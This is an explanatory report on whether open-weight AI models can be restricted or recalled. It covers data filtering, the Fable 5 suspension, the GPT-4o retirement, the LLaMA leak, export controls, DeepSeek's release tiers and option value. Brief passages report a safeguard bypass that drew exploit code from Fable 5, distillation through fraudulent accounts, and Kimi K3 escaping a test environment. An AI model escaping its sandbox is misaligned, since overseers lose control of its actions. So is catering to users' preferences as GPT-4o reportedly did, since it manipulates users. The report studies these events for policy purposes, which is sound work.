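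In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also suppressed medical knowledge during training. Restoring that knowledge in a one-billion-parameter model took more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

A related method concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model, which the developer can remove before release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, another 2026 paper, explains that one training run could then produce two versions of the model. The developer could publish the version without the knowledge and offer the complete one only to trusted users.

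All these experiments used small models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but Kimi K3 is about 400 times the size of even the *Deep Ignorance* models. A larger model may learn more from the few dangerous passages that a filter misses, or work out missing facts from harmless ones. Medical exams and multiple-choice questions also can't show whether a filtered model could still help with a real weapon.

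Filtering also has to happen before a model is trained. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability afterward would have to train a new model to filter it out. Even then, someone intent on misuse could keep the old model or choose a rival's unfiltered one. Filtering a new model therefore reduces misuse mainly when that model would otherwise have been more dangerous than those already available.

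## Can a model be recalled after release?

The host of a closed model can switch it off for every customer within hours. Nobody can switch off every copy of a model that people have downloaded, although governments and companies can make it harder to find and, if it is large, harder to run. Even a complete shutdown does not remove similar abilities from rival models or erase what other developers have copied.

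### Four meanings of recall

People use the word "recall" for at least four things:

1. **Stopping new access.** Nobody else can download the model or sign up to use it.
2. **Disabling existing copies.** People who already have the model can no longer run it.
3. **Removing derivatives.** Models that other people have built from it disappear too.
4. **Erasing the know-how.** Nobody can recreate the model's abilities from published methods, saved answers or experience.

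| | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping new access | Possible within hours | Possible on websites that cooperate, but people can still share copies |
| Disabling existing copies | Possible, unless someone has taken the weights | Only machine by machine, if the owner agrees or the police seize it |
| Removing derivatives | Possible for versions on the host's own service | Possible only on websites and hosts that cooperate |
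| Erasing the know-how | Impossible | Impossible |

A host has nearly total control over derivatives on its own service. When OpenAI shuts down a model, the versions that customers have fine-tuned through its service stop working on the same day.

### The 18-day recall of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow flaw should not be grounds for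 recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then gave the exploit task to eight other models, and all of them could do it. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which people could download. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the order was unnecessary, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

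The government lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of joint work with the company, according to Fortune (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless programming requests more often.

The recall stopped all authorised use of Fable 5 in a few hours, but if Anthropic's tests are right, it left the ability that had worried the government as widely available as before. The recall was also much broader than the order required. Partial recalls will be possible only if hosts know more about their customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

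R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers of open models and showed foreign customers that the US government had a "kill switch". Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and, Lawfare reports, advertised borderless access. Z.ai must have trained the model long before, so only the marketing could have been a response to the order. Open models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose sharply over the summer, but it had been rising since April, and the new open models were better. The order's effect on customers' choices is therefore unclear. If the argument is right, a government that recalls closed models drives some customers to open models, which it cannot recall.

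### How users delayed the retirement of GPT-4o

Fable 5 had been available for three days when Anthropic switched it off, so few people had come to rely on it. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. It took much longer to retire the model for good:

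| Date | What ended |
|---|---|
| 13 February 2026 | Ordinary use in ChatGPT |
| 3 April 2026 | Business customers' use in custom versions of ChatGPT |
| 23 October 2026 | The earliest version offered to software developers |
| 14 January 2027 (planned) | The last two text versions offered to developers |

The last planned shutdown comes 17 months after the first attempt. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date.

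The protesters had become dependent on GPT-4o in different ways. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 13% described relying on the model for work, and 27% expressed emotional attachment to it. One user had named the chatbot Rui and felt that it was no longer Rui on any other model. The posts came from 381 accounts, so they represent a vocal group rather than ChatGPT's users in general.

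Lai also found that the lack of choice affected how people protested. About half of the posts with words such as "forced" contained demands for rights, compared with 15% of posts with milder complaints about choice or none. Only 31 posts used such strong language, but the pattern suggests that people would resist a recall less if they had some warning and an alternative.

OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before the February retirement. By then, according to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and newer models offered more of the warmth that people had missed. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that protest peaked around this second retirement, but OpenAI went ahead with it. The company seems to have responded less to the volume of protest than to how many customers still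 needed the model and whether it could offer them a substitute.

This was an ordinary commercial retirement, so it doesn't show that users could have stopped an emergency recall. OpenAI normally gives developers at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but reserves the right to move faster for safety reasons. Still, if hospitals or power companies had built systems that depended on a model, switching it off overnight could itself endanger people, so officials would want stronger evidence before ordering it.

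Users may resist a model's retirement most strongly when they like the quality that makes it harmful. VentureBeat reported one critic's view that the campaign to keep GPT-4o was itself evidence against the model, which had catered to people's preferences so well that they resisted its retirement. That explanation may fit some users who were emotionally attached to the model, but it is too simple for those who had built it into their work.

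Some users asked for the weights. Wu found a specific demand in 27,560 posts, and in 976 of these, users asked for long-term preservation or a way to use the model independently, which included open weights. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that the campaign was still active in October 2026, when a supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the finished model as an archive, without its training data or methods. Publishing GPT-4o might add little danger because the model is old. But if developers routinely published the models they retired, they would give up the ability to recall each one at the same time as they stopped monitoring its use.

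### How closed models escape their hosts

A developer can switch off only the copies it controls. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a language model, Miqu, on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that it was an early version of one of the company's closed models and that a customer's employee had leaked it. Mistral did not try very hard to suppress it. Its chief executive suggested, apparently as a joke, that the user credit Mistral.

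Hackers or spies who stole a developer's weights could use them as freely as someone who downloaded an open model. The large size of the files gives some protection, and Anthropic limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so a thief would need more time and be easier to notice. Few thefts are publicly known, but a developer might not notice one or might choose not to announce it.

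Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking its weights, by training their own model on its answers. This is called distillation, and developers also use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through the fraudulent accounts described earlier. Anthropic could ban the accounts but could not recover the answers, so any model trained on them would keep working, without Anthropic's filters, even if Anthropic switched off Claude.

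Distillation produces an incomplete copy. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions used to train a large model from scratch. A rival therefore needs to have a good model already, and distillation improves that model mainly in the areas the rival asks about. But all three companies that Anthropic accused publish weights, so abilities taken from a closed model could end up in an open one that nobody can recall.

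### What happened when LLaMA leaked

Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers on 24 February 2023, and on 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on the online forum 4chan. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's own GitHub page. The weights were shared as a torrent, in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to one another, so there was no central server to shut down.

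Meta sent copyright takedown requests. GitHub removed a popular program that downloaded the weights, and copies disappeared from Hugging Face, but the torrent kept working. The program's author questioned whether copyright covers weights.

People were already building on LLaMA. On 10 March a programmer released software for running it on a laptop. Three days later, researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a model they had made for less than $600 by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. They soon took down their public demonstration because it was costly to run and gave false answers, but the training examples and code remained online, so others could rebuild the model.

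Another group published its derivative, Vicuna, as a list of the differences between its weights and LLaMA's. The group did this to respect Meta's licence, since the list was useless without the original weights. But anyone with the leaked LLaMA files could combine them with the list, so removing copies of LLaMA from websites did not disable Vicuna for people who already had those files.

The takedowns made LLaMA slightly harder to find for a few months, until Meta openly released its successor in July. Meta had never treated the model as a serious danger, and it relied on copyright notices rather than criminal law. A government trying to suppress a dangerous model could go further, but it would also struggle to remove private copies.

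### Websites, cloud companies and chips

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that governments can still restrict a published model at the right chokepoints. The most obvious is the website that distributes the model. In June 2022, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on abusive forum posts, after people had downloaded it more than 1,000 times. Those copies still worked, but anyone who didn't already have one had to find the model elsewhere.

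Cloud companies matter more for the largest models. Even compressed to half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which would require 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few private misusers own that many chips, so most would have to rent them from a company that a government can regulate. The US government once proposed requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train powerful models, but the rule never took effect.

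In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues for bans, saying that an American ban could reach both model-sharing sites and the large cloud companies. It would push a dangerous model into the same underground market as stolen credit cards, where ordinary companies would not go. He answers the objection that only outlaws would then have the model by noting that governments ban guns and images of child abuse even though some people break those laws. The comparison with guns is weak because nobody can copy a gun for free. Illegal images are a better comparison because they are also files, and bans have kept them off mainstream websites without eliminating them.

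MacCarthy quotes the opposing view from the journalist Tony Peng, who says that weights spread around the world in minutes and that a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach offshore computers and foreign companies. He thinks the answer is to cooperate with other governments, particularly China's.

One side is concerned with accidents and the other with deliberate attacks. An AI agent may attack another company's systems without anyone intending it to, and MacCarthy notes that Kimi K3 has already escaped from a test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's site. Such accidents can happen wherever people use the model, and most users are law-abiding, so a ban that kept most of those law-abiding users away would prevent many accidents. Peng's objection is much stronger for deliberate attacks,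 because a few people with private copies could be responsible for nearly all the harm.

Export rules are better suited to models that their developers have not yet published. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It excluded published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, because an adversary would have no reason to steal such a model. As open models improved, more closed models would have fallen outside the rule. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

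Requiring a licence to export open weights would effectively end open release because, as Just Security points out, developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy. The requirement could stop future releases from spreading freely, but it could not recall copies of models already released.

### When smaller models gain the same abilities

Cloud companies and chips are useful control points only while a dangerous ability requires a large model. A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed in the same way as the Kimi K3 example, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a gaming graphics card. People can run it without renting hardware, so a government would have to restrict ordinary computers to stop them.

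Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open models able to run on one high-end gaming graphics card matched the leading models of six to twelve months earlier. The true delay could be longer, because the estimate relies on standard tests, which may overstate small models' abilities. Anthropic had Haiku 4.5 write an exploit, which suggests that some narrow skills reach small models quickly, though the exploit was an easy one.

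If a small model took a year to match a large one, blocking the large model at cloud companies would delay access to its abilities by up to a year for people without their own hardware. The delay could help in cybersecurity, where defenders could use the new abilities to find and fix flaws first. It would help less against a danger that nobody could prepare for in a year. Model-sharing sites would remain a useful control point for models of any size, but small files are the easiest to pass around privately.

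### Recall under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between withdrawing an AI system and recalling it. Under Article 3, withdrawal means any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall applies to a system already made available to deployers, and means any measure that aims to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Withdrawal roughly corresponds to stopping new access, and recall to disabling existing copies. Neither definition mentions derivatives or know-how.

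Both definitions are based on what a measure aims to achieve, so a company's action could legally count as a "recall" even if it disabled very few copies. The term "deployers" also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as a hobbyist with a copy at home.

Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots and agents, to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act's AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider ignores a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have used it to withdraw or recall a model.

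The Commission's power would work well against the host of a closed model, which could cut off European customers without shutting down the service elsewhere. The publisher of an open model could remove its official download page, warn users and ask other websites to delete their copies, but it could not disable the copies people already had. The definitions in Article 3 refer to AI systems, whereas Article 93 refers to recalling a model, so it is unclear how much such a publisher would be legally required to achieve. Özcan and colleagues explain that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release because monitoring afterwards is so hard.

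### How often ordinary recalls succeed

Recalls of physical products are rarely complete, even when manufacturers have big advantages over the publisher of an open model. American car makers can find most owners through registration records, write to them and offer a free repair that makes the car safer. Owners bring in roughly two-thirds of recalled vehicles, and a smaller share of older ones. Millions of cars with defective Takata airbags were still on the road years after the recalls began, even though the airbags had killed more than 20 people in the United States.

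Recalls work much less well when manufacturers don't know who has the product. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported in 2017 that companies had corrected only about 6% of recalled items already in consumers' hands, but most of those still in shops and warehouses. Similarly, a recall of an open model would probably work well at Hugging Face and the big cloud companies but poorly on private machines.

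Private copies of a model may be harder to recall than household goods. A faulty heater eventually breaks, but model weights don't wear out, and a criminal has as little reason to give up a model as to patch it. But a company that runs an open model can usually replace it more cheaply than a family can replace a car, so lawful businesses might comply with a recall at a higher rate than drivers do.

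### Does obsolescence work as a slow recall?

Most people stop using a model when a better or cheaper one appears, as happened with Llama. This reduces the risk of accidents in the same way as banning websites and cloud companies from offering the model, but with less disruption because users leave by choice. Some use always continues, because old models remain inside products that nobody updates. Newer models also don't stop someone from keeping an old one for a particular harmful use.

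Whether that person remains dangerous depends on how quickly defences improve. Suppose a model can break into the software that companies were using in 2026. By 2030, newer models may have helped defenders find and fix most of the flaws it could exploit. The old model, though unchanged, would then mainly threaten unpatched devices.

Suppose a model could give someone with little training enough help to make a pandemic virus. A better model released in 2030 would not make the virus any less infectious. Vaccines, screening of DNA orders and early detection could reduce the danger, but these defences may take many years to build and have to work almost everywhere. Until they are in place, the old model would be as dangerous as on the day of its release.

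A released model could become more dangerous as hardware gets cheaper. Suppose running a large model requires 18 chips at $30,000 each, or $540,000 in total, and the cost of equivalent hardware halves every two and a half years. After ten years, the hardware would cost about $34,000. People may also find better ways to fine-tune the old model or connect it to tools. A cloud company's refusal to host the model would therefore stop fewer people each year, even as lawful users forgot about it.

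## Does each open release make the next one easier to approve?

Each open release makes the next one easier to approve when developers judge a model only by how much it adds to what people can already download. Nobody can recall the models already in circulation, so every release that improves on them permanently raises the baseline. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities can prevent this. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy uses both kinds of test. Several closed developers have reserved the right to relax their own limits if a rival goes first.

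This kind of path dependence works through rules, so it can happen even in a market where users switch freely.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify who might misuse the model, and how.
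2. Estimate how serious that threat already is without open models.
3. Consider the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A model that writes convincing phishing emails, for instance, adds little risk if criminals can already write them and the main obstacle is the spam filter. Kapoor and colleagues found that much of the misuse research skipped some of these steps, so it could not show whether marginal risk was high or low. They asked researchers to fill this gap, developers to state which safeguards they leave to the companies that use their models, and governments to check whether new rules would burden open developers more than closed ones.

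The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, adopted the idea in a July 2024 report. It compared open models with closed ones and with older technology, and considered marginal benefits alongside marginal risks. The NTIA concluded that the evidence at the time did not justify restricting open weights, but it did not rule out later restrictions. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act, if necessary by restricting access to weights.

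President Biden had requested the report in an executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in his first weeks in office and asked for a new plan, as the think tank CSIS recounts in *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. The resulting AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and left release decisions to developers. American policy still follows the NTIA's advice against general restrictions on open weights, but for a different reason. The NTIA wanted to wait for better evidence, whereas the plan presented American open models as a way to gain influence abroad. Under the plan, government experts are to test advanced models for security risks, but it set no level of danger at which the government would restrict weights.

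The American measures against Chinese models in 2026, such as the limits on DeepSeek in federal procurement, depend on where a model comes from, not on its marginal risk. They would not apply to an equally capable American model.

### How small steps add up

If developers release ten open models one after another, each scoring 5% higher on some dangerous task than the best open model before it, a starting score of 100 rises to 105 with the first release, 128 with the fifth and 163 with the tenth. A rule that allowed any release scoring up to 10% above the best existing open model would approve all ten, but it would have rejected the tenth if its developer had tried to release it at the start.

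A fixed limit of 130 would have stopped the sixth release, which scores 134, however little it improved on the fifth. The relative rule sets no ceiling, and scores rise faster when releases are more frequent. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because each developer can truthfully argue that its own release made little difference.

Small improvements are also easy to miss. On a test of 200 tasks, a model that solves half of them has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so a real improvement from 50% to 52.5% would usually be too small to detect. But a small improvement can matter a lot when a task has many steps. If an attack requires 20 steps in a row and a model has an 80% chance of completing each one, the attack works about 1.2% of the time. Raising the chance to 84%, a 5% relative improvement, makes it work 3.1% of the time, more than two and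 a half times as often.

A marginal-risk test can avoid this drift if its baseline stays fixed. Kapoor and colleagues used the threat without any open models as their baseline, rather than the threat given the latest one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar test from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which a harm is "net new" only if people could not already cause it without advanced AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021. If the example's score of 100 represented the tools of 2021, the tenth release would show the full 63% increase.

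### DeepSeek's three tiers

Under its policy, DeepSeek would first compare each new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed models available from other developers. It would make separate comparisons for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. It would not use a model's overall ranking because, as ChinaTechNews explains, a model that is unexceptional overall could still be among the most dangerous in one area.

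The comparison determines what DeepSeek has to do before publishing the weights:

| Tier | Ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Routine assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
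| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a sufficient margin of safety, documented internally, and the committee's approval |

A red line is a level of risk that a developer treats as intolerable. DeepSeek based its red lines on version 2.0 of a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to 观察者网, the red lines fall into five categories, and assessors define the risk by where people would use a model, who might misuse it and which abilities would make the harm possible. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which applied version 1.0, also used "yellow lines" as early warnings.

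In the testing described by the Chinese technology site 智东西 in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), assessors would ask what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in each form of release would reduce the risk enough. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) gives the example of a model that can deceive people but may have no tendency to do so.

Every model that DeepSeek planned to publish would also have to go through the tests without service-level safeguards. Those safeguards had made a large difference in Concordia AI's test of a DeepSeek model. Hosting and publication would need separate approvals, so DeepSeek could offer a model online while keeping its weights private. For L2 models, the company would prioritize safeguards that still work after someone downloads the weights, including filtering the training data.

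Much would still depend on judgement, because DeepSeek set no numerical limits and the accounts of the policy do not define a "sufficient" margin. The company would have to consider a staged release for an L2 model but would not be required to carry one out. The ethics committee would have at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's managers and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and could invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews adds that DeepSeek required the teams that test models to be independent of those that manage releases, which would give testers some protection from pressure to approve a launch.

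DeepSeek promised to publish a summary of the test results and its reasons for each release, but not the full analysis of the safety margin. Outsiders would learn that the committee had approved a model, but they would not be able to check how close it was to a red line. By contrast, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), companies that sign the EU's code of practice must set clear and measurable thresholds for each major risk and explain how these guide their decisions. DeepSeek took the policy down within a day, so it is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound by it.

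### Would the red lines stop the drift?

Both of DeepSeek's comparisons change over time, so the red lines are the only part of its system that can stay fixed. More of DeepSeek's future models qualify for L1 whenever a developer publishes a stronger open model, and fewer qualify for L3 as closed developers improve their models. A model that belonged in L3 in December 2026 could therefore fall into L2 a year later, even though it was just as dangerous.

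In the ten-release example, each new model beats the best open one, so all ten would be at least L2 and need a red-line analysis. With a red line at 130, DeepSeek would have to stop after the fifth release. If every developer followed the same policy and tested accurately, no open model could cross the line, because any model that set a new record would first have to pass the analysis.

But some developers will not follow it, and L1 has no equivalent check. If a less careful rival published a model that scored 150, DeepSeek could place its own model with a score of 145 in L1 and release it without a red-line analysis, although it was well over the line. DeepSeek said it would not release a model if it judged the remaining risk unacceptable. 智东西 also reports that DeepSeek's risk estimates would include a model's cumulative contribution to a danger as well as its marginal one. Cumulative contribution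 is the right thing to measure, but the published conditions do not specify how much of it would block a release. DeepSeek could fix this by requiring a red-line analysis for every open release, whatever its tier.

### When a rival goes first

Closed developers also have to decide how to respond to less careful rivals. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with published safety frameworks and identifies capability thresholds as a common element. When a model reaches such a threshold, the company has to strengthen its safeguards. In principle these are fixed limits. However, three of the best-known frameworks, in versions from 2025, included an exception for what other developers do:

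| Framework | What another developer does | How the company may respond | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own requirements | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate |
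| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Does not adopt similar protections | Decide not to adopt some of its own | No comparable list |

OpenAI's exception is the hardest to abuse, because the company has to announce when it uses the exception and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's exception could apply before a rival had released anything, so using it would rely partly on a forecast. Google DeepMind's exception gives the company the most freedom. The company reasoned that some precautions do little for society unless the whole industry takes them.

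A powerful open release could trigger any of these exceptions, because a downloaded model has no service-level safeguards. A closed developer might then weaken the filters on its own hosted model, which would reduce oversight of people who never use open models. That damage would be easier to repair, though, since the developer can restore a filter within days.

### When does refusing a release buy no safety?

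The main defence of judging releases by marginal risk is that refusing to publish what people can already get deprives researchers and businesses of a useful model without making anyone safer. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict a model only if it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. These measures include screening by companies that sell materials that could be used to make biological weapons, and fraud checks by banks. The article warns that keeping open models behind closed ones would leave everyone dependent on a few large companies.

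The article also claims that even the best models gave malicious users only a negligible advantage. But it dates from August 2025, before Anthropic uncovered the espionage campaign run with Claude and before models' hacking ability jumped in April 2026. The general argument doesn't depend on that claim, but it needs an up-to-date baseline of actual harm.

OpenAI used a version of this argument for gpt-oss. According to AI Frontiers, the company approved the release partly because the model was less capable than the best closed ones, including GPT-5, which it launched two days later. That comparison is a poor guide to marginal risk, because GPT-5 came with a host's safeguards and gpt-oss did not. OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss describes a better test, in which the company retrained the model to make it as dangerous as possible. The retrained model stayed below OpenAI's own threshold for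 high biological risk, and existing open models came close to matching it on most of the biology tests. OpenAI therefore had both a fixed limit and a comparison with what people could already download.

The defence holds when the existing model is a real substitute for the new one, meaning that the same people can get it, run it at a similar cost and use it without supervision. Kimi K3, for example, is too large for most people to run themselves. A slightly weaker model that ran on a gaming graphics card would let far more people use almost the same abilities in private. DeepSeek would place that model in L1 if it judged only ability, although the model's marginal risk could be large.

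Developers sometimes argue that they may as well publish a model because a rival soon will. This argument is weaker than pointing to a model that people can already download, because the prediction may be wrong. Even if it's right, waiting could give defenders useful time.

Comparing two models leaves out the influence that a refusal can also have on other developers. 观察者网 reports that shortly before DeepSeek published its policy, Alibaba and Tencent announced that they would reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The three companies may have been responding to the same dangers rather than to one another. Either way, their decisions show that developers can become more cautious as open models improve, so approval does not inevitably become easier.

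Fixed limits also need revision sometimes. If companies become much better at patching their software, a developer might reasonably raise its limit on models' hacking ability. A rival's release is not a good reason to raise the limit, because it leaves potential victims no better protected.

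## Is it easier to reverse an open path or a closed one?

For a single model, a closed path is much easier to reverse, because the developer can publish the weights at any time but nobody can withdraw weights that are already public. The difference is smaller for a whole ecosystem. Developers can stop publishing new models, and many users would then gradually abandon the old ones. A long period of closure could leave too few outside experts and independent companies for reopening to be easy. Nobody has seen either change happen in full, because some developers have kept publishing models while others have kept theirs closed.

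### The value of waiting

Two papers from 1974 explain why people should be more cautious about choices they can't reverse. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on wild land. People who wait can still build next year, but they can't get the wilderness back once they have built. If they expect to learn more about what the land is worth, they should be more reluctant to build now than the average of the good and bad outcomes would suggest. Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

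Suppose that publishing a model's weights, as well as hosting it, is worth 10 to society in each of two periods. There is a 15% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it does 100 of harm. The developer can publish now, or spend the first period finding out whether the model is dangerous:

| | Safe model (85%) | Dangerous model (15%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 | 20 − 100 = −80 | 5 |
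| Wait, then publish only if safe | 10 | 0 | 8.5 |

A developer that compared publishing now with never publishing would publish now, since 5 is better than nothing. Waiting is better still, because it gives up one period of benefits to avoid all of the harm.

The numbers are invented, and different ones can reverse the result. If the chance of danger were below about 11%, publishing at once would be better. For the delay to be worthwhile, the developer's tests would also have to catch about three-quarters of dangerous models, assuming it then published the ones they missed.

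### If a rival publishes first

A developer controls only its own model. Suppose that, with probability q, a rival will publish an equally dangerous model during the wait, and that a second such model adds no further harm. Waiting is then worth 8.5 − 15q and loses its advantage once q passes about 0.23, so even a modest chance of a rival's release can make waiting look pointless.

However, this calculation includes the harm from the rival's model but not the benefits to its users. A company or government that cared only about the success of its own models might reason this way. If the benefits to the rival's users count in full, waiting is worth 8.5 − 3.5q, which never falls below the 5 from publishing at once. For the world as a whole, the chance that someone else will publish makes waiting less valuable but is not a reason to go first. Going first would need another justification, such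 as the rival's model being less safe.

The more developers who can publish a dangerous model, the more likely it is that one of them will. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how, when any member of a group can act alone, the member who most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to act. If ten developers have the same dangerous model, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, there is a 65% chance that at least one will publish it. If they decided by majority vote, the chance of publication would be about one in 7,000. Real developers use similar tests and tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote would help less than in this example.

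Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should defer more to the group's judgement. Competing companies might hesitate to do so, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. According to the office of Sen. Schiff (2026), a bipartisan bill announced in July 2026 would let them coordinate to delay or limit high-risk models, if they gave written notice first and acted only to reduce security risks. The bill could not make an incautious developer join them, and one developer willing to publish is enough to make such a model public. The developers of the strongest open models are in China.

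### Learning while control is still possible

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that makes waiting harder than the example suggests. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know little about the harm it will do. By the time they understand the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong.

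Hosting a model before publishing its weights follows this advice. The developer can learn from real use and still withdraw the model. But hosted use doesn't show what people would do with the weights, so the developer also has to retrain the model to see how dangerous others could make it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Some harms may take longer to appear than a developer is willing to wait.

The US government chose to gather evidence while releases continued. Under the plan recommended by the NTIA, officials would track indicators of risk, including the gap in ability between open and closed models, and compare them with set thresholds to decide when to act. This approach suits dangers that grow gradually, because each release provides evidence about the next, but it works badly for sudden ones. If one model were the first that could help an amateur cause a pandemic, the evidence from its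 use would come too late for anyone to withhold it.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short and medium term, because more people could use the technology. His main long-term worry was that it would make the race between developers closer. A developer with a big lead can pause to make its system safer, but one whose rivals are just behind may not dare to. But openness also makes it less likely that one small group will control advanced AI, so he thought the overall effect was unclear.

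Open models now trail the best closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, which limits how long a closed developer can pause before an open model catches up. Bostrom's worry therefore looks more realistic than it did in 2017, although open release is only one reason the race is close. He was more positive about sharing safety techniques. A developer can usually publish these without publishing the model, so it gains some of the benefits of openness and can still change its mind about releasing the model.

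### Can closure become permanent?

Publishing the weights of a closed model takes little more than an upload, but it is useful only if other people can use them. If, during a period of closure, engineers find other work, toolmakers drop support for open models and hosting companies shut down, publishing in the second period of the example might be worth much less than 10. If it lost more than about 41% of its value, waiting would be worse than publishing at once, even with no rival.

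The companies that benefit from closure might also help keep it in place. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that if a handful of closed developers dominated American AI, they could capture their regulators, leading to rules that keep new competitors out. This argument is plausible, but the paper supports its wider case mainly with comparisons to electric cars, Linux and Android, not with evidence about AI regulation.

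So far, the biggest closed developers have not united behind restrictions. In July 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google were missing at first but signed within days, as Masnick (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. Anthropic did not sign. It says it opposes a ban, though Masnick argues that the restrictions it wants would remove everything that makes open models useful. Public letters are, however, weak evidence of what companies tell lawmakers in private.

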